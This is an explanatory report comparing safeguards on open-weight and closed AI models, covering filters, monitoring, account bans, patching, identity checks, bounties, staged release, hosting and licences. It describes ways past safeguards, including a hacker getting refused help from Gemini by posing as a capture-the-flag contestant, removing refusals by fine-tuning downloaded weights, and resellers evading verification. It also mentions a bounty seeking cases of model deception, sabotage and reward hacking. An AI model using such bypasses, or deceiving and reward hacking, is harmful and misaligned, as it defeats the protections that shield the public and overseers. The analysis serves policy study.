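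The design comes from Safety Reasoner, a tool that OpenAI uses on its own products. On an internal OpenAI test that requires the right verdict under several policies at once, the published models did better than GPT-5's reasoning model. But they are slow and expensive to run on all content, and a conventional filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. OpenAI limits the expense on its own products by using small, fast filters to select suspicious content for Safety Reasoner to examine. In some launches, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16 percent of the total computing. A small company that downloads the models has to build and pay for the rest of this system itself.

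It also has to supply the rules. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* offered ready-made policies on six subjects, including graphic violence, harmful body ideals and dangerous challenges. None of the six is specifically about biological weapons or hacking. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and cautions that they do not reflect all of its own policies or safeguards.

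Google's ShieldGemma 2 has a narrower scope, checking images for dangerous, sexually explicit and violent content. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* describes training data in English only. ShieldGemma 2 might help a school that lets pupils upload pictures to a Gemma-based tutor, but it would not flag a typed question about growing a pathogen.

These filters protect people who want them, such as the school, its pupils and a company worried about its reputation. But someone who downloads gpt-oss to plan an attack can leave the filter out, and OpenAI writes that developers decide "how, if at all," to use the filter's conclusions. Casper and colleagues therefore exclude such tools from their list of safeguards for open weights.

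### Do open models get stronger protection than closed ones?

There is some evidence that OpenAI and Meta build more protection into their open models than into their closed ones, but not much evidence that Google or Mistral do. A company with both kinds of model might do this because its closed models also have filters and monitoring around them.

OpenAI gave gpt-oss largely the same built-in protections as its closed models, including GPT-4o's filters and OpenAI's latest refusal training. It also halved the biology data for gpt-oss, which it had not done for o4-mini. This is the clearest case of a company applying a stronger measure to an open model, but it had no measurable benefit. Meta's extra safety training for Muse Spark Open may be another case, but Meta has published no figures for it.

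Google seems to treat its Gemma and Gemini models much alike. Gemma 4 and Gemini follow the same content policies. An outside evaluation found that Google DeepMind's public summary of Gemma 4's training data differs only minimally from the one for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and gave the Gemma 4 summary a C, mainly for lack of detail. The technical report mentions filtering out personal information and unsafe text but does not mention a filter for weapons-related biology, though Google may use one without disclosing it.

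Mistral Large 4's refusals rose slightly because of work to finish the model, not a separate effort to prepare it for open release. None of the four companies appears to have published a general-purpose model with a filter as strict as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, or with training meant to resist tampering.

The available methods for tamper resistance either fail or ruin the model. Strict filtering of the training data is cheap and better supported by evidence, but a developer has to do it before the main training begins. That is simplest for a model like gpt-oss, which OpenAI trained separately from the products it sells. Muse Spark and Mistral Large 4 each had a single main training run for both paying customers and downloaders, so a strict filter would have removed the same biology knowledge for both groups.

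O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could limit that loss by filtering the model for everyone and keeping the sensitive material in a separate database. The closed version would consult the database only for customers the company trusts. A pharmaceutical firm could then get answers about dangerous viruses, while the published weights would contain much less of that knowledge.

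## Controls that work only while the developer runs the model

To reserve sensitive answers for customers it trusts, a company must know who is asking, which usually means running the model itself. Many protections on closed models depend on this. Google DeepMind's framework lists six safeguards the company may use when a model reaches a misuse threshold: safety training, monitoring, account moderation, jailbreak detection and patching, user verification, and bug bounties. Of these, only safety training is included in the files people download when a company publishes a model.

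### Google's six safeguards, for Gemini and for a downloaded Gemma

Google trains both Gemini and Gemma to refuse forbidden requests. Anyone with Gemma's weights can train its refusals away without Google's involvement, but outsiders can't do this with Gemini because Google keeps its weights closed.

Monitoring lets Google look for misuse in people's requests to Gemini and in Gemini's answers. If Google approved a model because it expected few attempts at misuse, and monitoring then revealed many, it could revise its safety case and tighten the protections.

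Google also commits to "monitoring downstream model usage" of Gemma in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, but doesn't explain how. It cannot see what people type into their own copies, so it presumably means public signs of use. In August 2026, for example, the Hugging Face page for Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B* showed about 91,000 downloads in the past month, 13 fine-tuned versions and 34 compressed ones. A developer could check whether the 13 fine-tuned versions still refused harmful requests, but it would not find versions that people kept private.

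Account moderation means warning, restricting or banning users. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. That November, Google's threat researchers reported that a hacker linked to China had asked Gemini for help with a break-in and been refused, then got answers by claiming to be taking part in a capture-the-flag contest. Google closes accounts that it connects with such activity and uses what it learns to strengthen Gemini's defences. If the hacker had used Gemma on a private machine, Google would not have known about the attempt or had an account to close.

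Patching works on a closed model because the developer can replace the version everyone uses. OpenAI updated two of its closed GPT-6 models in October 2026. Its safety document for the update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers jailbreaks, including ones spread over several messages, and the models' performance in cases that users had flagged. OpenAI can also switch off an old model. It plans to retire GPT-5.5-Cyber Preview, a model for security work, on 1 February 2027, and its users must move to another model by then.

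Google can publish a corrected Gemma, but it has to rely on people to install it. Mistral had this problem when one of the files it published with Medium 3.5 contained an error that made the model worse at handling long texts. Mistral corrected the file, but other people had already made compressed copies of the model using the old one, and Mistral could only warn users about those copies. Those users would benefit from the correction, but someone who downloaded a model for its weak refusals has no reason to install a version with stronger ones.

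User verification makes bans more effective, because a ban achieves little if the user can open another account in a minute. If each harmful request carries a 10 percent chance of a ban and an attack needs 40 such requests, the chance of finishing on one account is 0.9^40, or about 1.5 percent. But an attacker who can continue from a new account after each ban will lose four accounts on average and still finish. Those accounts become much harder to replace if each new one requires an identity document or proof of working for a real company. A developer could also check identities before letting people download an open model, but anyone it approved could pass the files to others.

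### A bounty for flaws in gpt-oss

A bug bounty pays outsiders to find and report flaws. Bounties also work for open models, and in some ways work better, because researchers can study the weights directly. OpenAI launched a similar contest on 5 August 2025, the day it published the gpt-oss weights, with a $500,000 prize fund for finding new safety problems in the smaller of the two models (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025).

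Participants had three weeks to submit up to five problems each, with a report detailed enough for others to reproduce them. Judges from OpenAI and other laboratories scored each problem on how severe, widespread, new and reproducible it was. OpenAI was mainly interested in how the model might misbehave by itself, and asked for cases of deception, sabotage, leaking data, and reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task.

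Because the contest began on the day of release, its results could not influence the decision to publish. OpenAI could use them to improve later models, but it could not correct the copies of gpt-oss that people already had. Businesses could use the results to decide where to trust the model.

A company that runs a bounty on a closed model can ask participants to keep a flaw secret until it has a fix. In its contest for the open model gpt-oss, OpenAI rewarded contestants for sharing their tools and notebooks, which helps other researchers. Any method they published for getting past the model's safeguards would keep working on existing copies. This probably does little additional harm, because an attacker with the weights can remove the refusals anyway.

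### Selling a model rated Critical

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work, on 5 November 2026, and rates it Critical for hacking. OpenAI's test results, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), help explain the rating. The model reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers, and wrote working attacks for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 166 with the same test software. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, classed as high severity.

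OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that in August the company divided its security programme, Daybreak, into two tiers, Blue and the higher Red. According to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), an organisation needs Red access and then a separate approval to use the model. The organisation's staff must log in through a central company system and confirm their identity in more than one way, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in. OpenAI began with a small group and intends to extend access to all Red customers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the limits to concern that the model could make cyberattacks much more powerful if misused.

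OpenAI charges $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, twice Astra's list price. This lets it earn money from a model it considers extremely dangerous, though from few customers.

The same test results that allow OpenAI to sell access to GPT-6 Cyber would rule out publishing its weights. OpenAI built the model to find flaws and prove that they are exploitable, so it can hardly argue that users won't get harmful help, even though its Preparedness Framework would allow that argument. Its safety case has to rest mostly on vetting and monitoring users, which it couldn't do for downloaded copies.

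According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company also trained the model to stay within limits that researchers set. For example, a security tester might have permission to examine only one company's network. As with refusals, an attacker with the weights could try to undo this training by fine-tuning the model.

Vetting can also fail, for example if an approved company employs a criminal or hackers get into its systems. OpenAI could then cut that customer off, which would limit the harm to what the model had already helped with.

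In biology, OpenAI seems to rely more on blocking answers than on choosing customers. It sold the GPT-5.6 models widely despite their High rating in biology, with filters on dangerous questions. This makes sense because few customers need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, so OpenAI can refuse nearly everyone without losing much business. In cybersecurity, security teams need much of the same help that attackers want, so a filter that blocked it for everyone would make the product useless to them.

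Google also treats limited access as a safeguard. Its framework lets it give a model to a few trusted testers without the usual assessment of dangerous capabilities, if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

### Releasing in stages and switching a model off

A developer that runs its own model can also start with a few users and widen access later. In June 2026, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to a small group of partners that the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*). OpenAI called this a temporary step and expected to make Sol more widely available within weeks. One reason it gave for the gradual release was that it was unsure what the model might do in combination with other tools. A developer that publishes weights cannot manage that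 uncertainty in the same way, because it cannot restrict access after publication.

Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after releasing them, to comply with a government ban on their use by foreign nationals. No company could have done this with a model that people had already downloaded.

Customers have reason to dislike the power to withdraw a model. Fable 5 was still offline two weeks later, and Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, said that almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. A European business that had built a product on Fable lost access to the model because of a dispute it had no part in. If it had built on Gemma, its product would have kept running. Withdrawing a model protects the public only if companies and governments do it for good reasons.

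### Open models on other companies' servers

Many people use open models through hosting companies and never download them. Meta names seven companies, including Groq and Baseten, that offered Muse Spark Open on release day. These hosts could restore most of the safeguards on Google's list for their users.

Mistral hosts other companies' models as well as developing its own. *Mistral Medium 3.5* (Mistral AI, 2026), the documentation for one of its own models, also lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek model. GLM-5.3's own safeguards are easy to bypass, so a host could make it considerably safer than the downloaded version by adding a good filter. Mistral published a small open-weight filter model called Shieldstral in August 2026, but it is unclear whether the company uses it on the Chinese models.

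Hosts also have commercial reasons to apply fewer controls. Several companies offer the same weights, so they compete largely on price and speed. A host with thin margins might not want to spend computing time on filtering, and a strict host may lose customers to a more permissive one.

Someone other than the developer therefore decides how much protection a hosted open model has. NVIDIA calls trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility" on its page for Medium 3.5, *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b*. That principle is reasonable, but it does not cover what happens when one party fails to do its share.

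Even so, hosted safeguards probably stop some misuse. Most people do not own computers that can run the largest open models, and a careless or unskilled attacker may use whichever service is easiest. A skilled group is more likely to rent or buy its own machines.

### Resold access to closed models

Some criminals still get access to closed models through illegal resellers. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It partly blamed hacking software that security teams had built to test their own defences. Attackers were using this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

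A reseller of this kind gets accounts with an AI company, honestly or by theft, and passes other people's requests through them. This defeats user verification because the company has checked the account holder, not the person making the request.

Requests sent through a reseller's account still pass through the company's filters, and the company can still keep records of them. An account that serves dozens of strangers may also look odd because it sends requests at all hours about unrelated targets. If the company closes the account, all the reseller's customers lose access, at least until the reseller finds another one. Nobody can cut off attackers in this way if they run an open model themselves.

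The agency did not say how many attackers used open models and how many used resellers. It found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. These attackers probably did not need anything as strong as GPT-6 Cyber, so the report is weak evidence about how well OpenAI's vetting protects its most dangerous model. It is better evidence that people can get around the ordinary limits on access to closed models, and that a developer cannot assume its customers are who they claim to be.

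### The privacy cost of monitoring

Monitoring requires honest users to let a company see their work. A security team that asks GPT-6 Cyber about an unpatched flaw has to send the details to OpenAI's servers. If hackers got into those records, they could find flaws that nobody had fixed. A team that runs Mistral Large 4 on its own machines avoids this risk but has to use a weaker model.

Doctors and lawyers have similar worries about patient and client confidentiality. A developer can reassure them by deleting requests quickly or not storing them at all, but then it can't notice a pattern that develops over several weeks. It could instead store only the requests that a filter flags, which protects most users' privacy but depends on the filter flagging the first suspicious question.

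### What the licences forbid

A developer can still set legal conditions on how people use published weights. Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma prohibited uses including illegal and malicious activities and attempts to get around the model's safety filters. Anyone who passed the model on had to bind the next user to the same restrictions. Google also reserved the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", although it had no obvious way to do so on someone else's computer.

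Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows use for any purpose. Google offers guidance in place of prohibitions. Its Responsible Generative AI Toolkit explains the technology's limits and advises developers on responsible use, and Google encourages them to choose safety settings that suit their products.

The table compares these terms with those of other open models:

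| Model | Licence | Limits on harmful use | Commercial limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 to 3 | Google's own terms | List of prohibited uses | None based on size |
| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| Llama 3.2 | Meta's community licence | Binding acceptable use policy | Separate licence for companies with over 700 million monthly users |
| Muse Spark Open | Muse Model License | None mentioned in Meta's announcement | Separate licence for companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue |
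| Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Modified MIT | Mistral's model card bars violating other people's rights | Exceptions for companies with large revenue |

Meta has changed its approach to licensing since Llama. It made the acceptable use policy part of the Llama 3.2 licence, so a user who broke the policy also broke the licence. Meta published Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, although Baseten, which hosts the model, mentions a usage policy for it too. When Meta announced Muse Spark Open, it mentioned only commercial terms.

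Mistral used the Apache 2.0 licence for Large 3 and for Small 4, which it released in March 2026. A month later, it gave Medium 3.5 a modified version of the MIT licence, another standard open-source licence, with exceptions for companies with large revenue. The Decoder called this a break with the earlier models. The Medium 3.5 model card also forbids using the model to violate other people's rights, including intellectual property rights, but does not list dangerous uses such as hacking or weapons.

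The newer licences focus more on money than on misuse. That may be partly because developers prefer a standard licence their lawyers already know. Google's change should also make it easier to claim the EU exemption for free and open-source models. The companies may also have concluded that use restrictions did little to prevent harm, but they have not said so publicly.

### A statement that Mistral may not have made

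Mistral appears to go further than Google. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, the card for Medium 3.5 includes the statement that "downstream deployers bear primary responsibility for use-case-specific safety controls". A deployer is a person or business that puts a model to use, for example in a product.

The quoted sentence is probably not Mistral's. It does not appear on Mistral's Hugging Face card, its documentation page, or its legal page for the model family, Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.0*, though Mistral may have edited the card since ConductAtlas captured it in July 2026. ConductAtlas says in its entry, *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety*, that it paraphrased the wording and inferred the division of responsibility partly from what such cards usually contain. It labels a summary in a related entry, *Modified MIT License for Open Weights*,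 as the work of an AI model that no person had read.

In practice, deployers of Mistral's Medium 3.5 have to handle safety themselves, with less help than Google gives users of Gemma. The model card explains how to install, run and fine-tune the model and reports its benchmark scores, but it does not describe any safety tests or recommend a filter.

Leaving these decisions to deployers makes sense for many products. A bank that builds a chatbot knows its customers and which subjects the chatbot should avoid, while Mistral knows neither. The bank also has a reputation to protect and regulators to answer to. But this approach doesn't stop someone who runs the model to plan an attack, because that person is also a deployer and has no wish to add safety controls.

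### Has anyone enforced a use restriction?

There appears to be no public case of Google, Meta or Mistral going to court over harmful use of downloaded weights. In November 2024, Reuters reported the best-known breach, in which researchers linked to the Chinese military adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta's policy prohibited military use, and the company said this use was unauthorised, but it had no practical way to stop researchers who already had the weights.

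After the weights of the first Llama model leaked in 2023, Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice over a tool for downloading them. Meta was trying to control copies of the model rather than what people did with them, and copies continued to circulate.

A ban on harmful use is harder to enforce. The developer has to learn of the harm, show that its model was involved, identify the person responsible and find a court with power over them. If the person used the model to commit a crime, the police can act without the licence. The licence mainly helps when the use is harmful but legal, or when the developer wants a hosting site to remove an altered version of its model.

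Meta and Mistral should find it easier to enforce their revenue limits. A company that earns more than $20 million a month is easy to find, has money to lose in a lawsuit and employs lawyers who read licences. Such a company is much more likely to ask Meta for permission than a criminal was to obey Gemma's list of prohibited uses.
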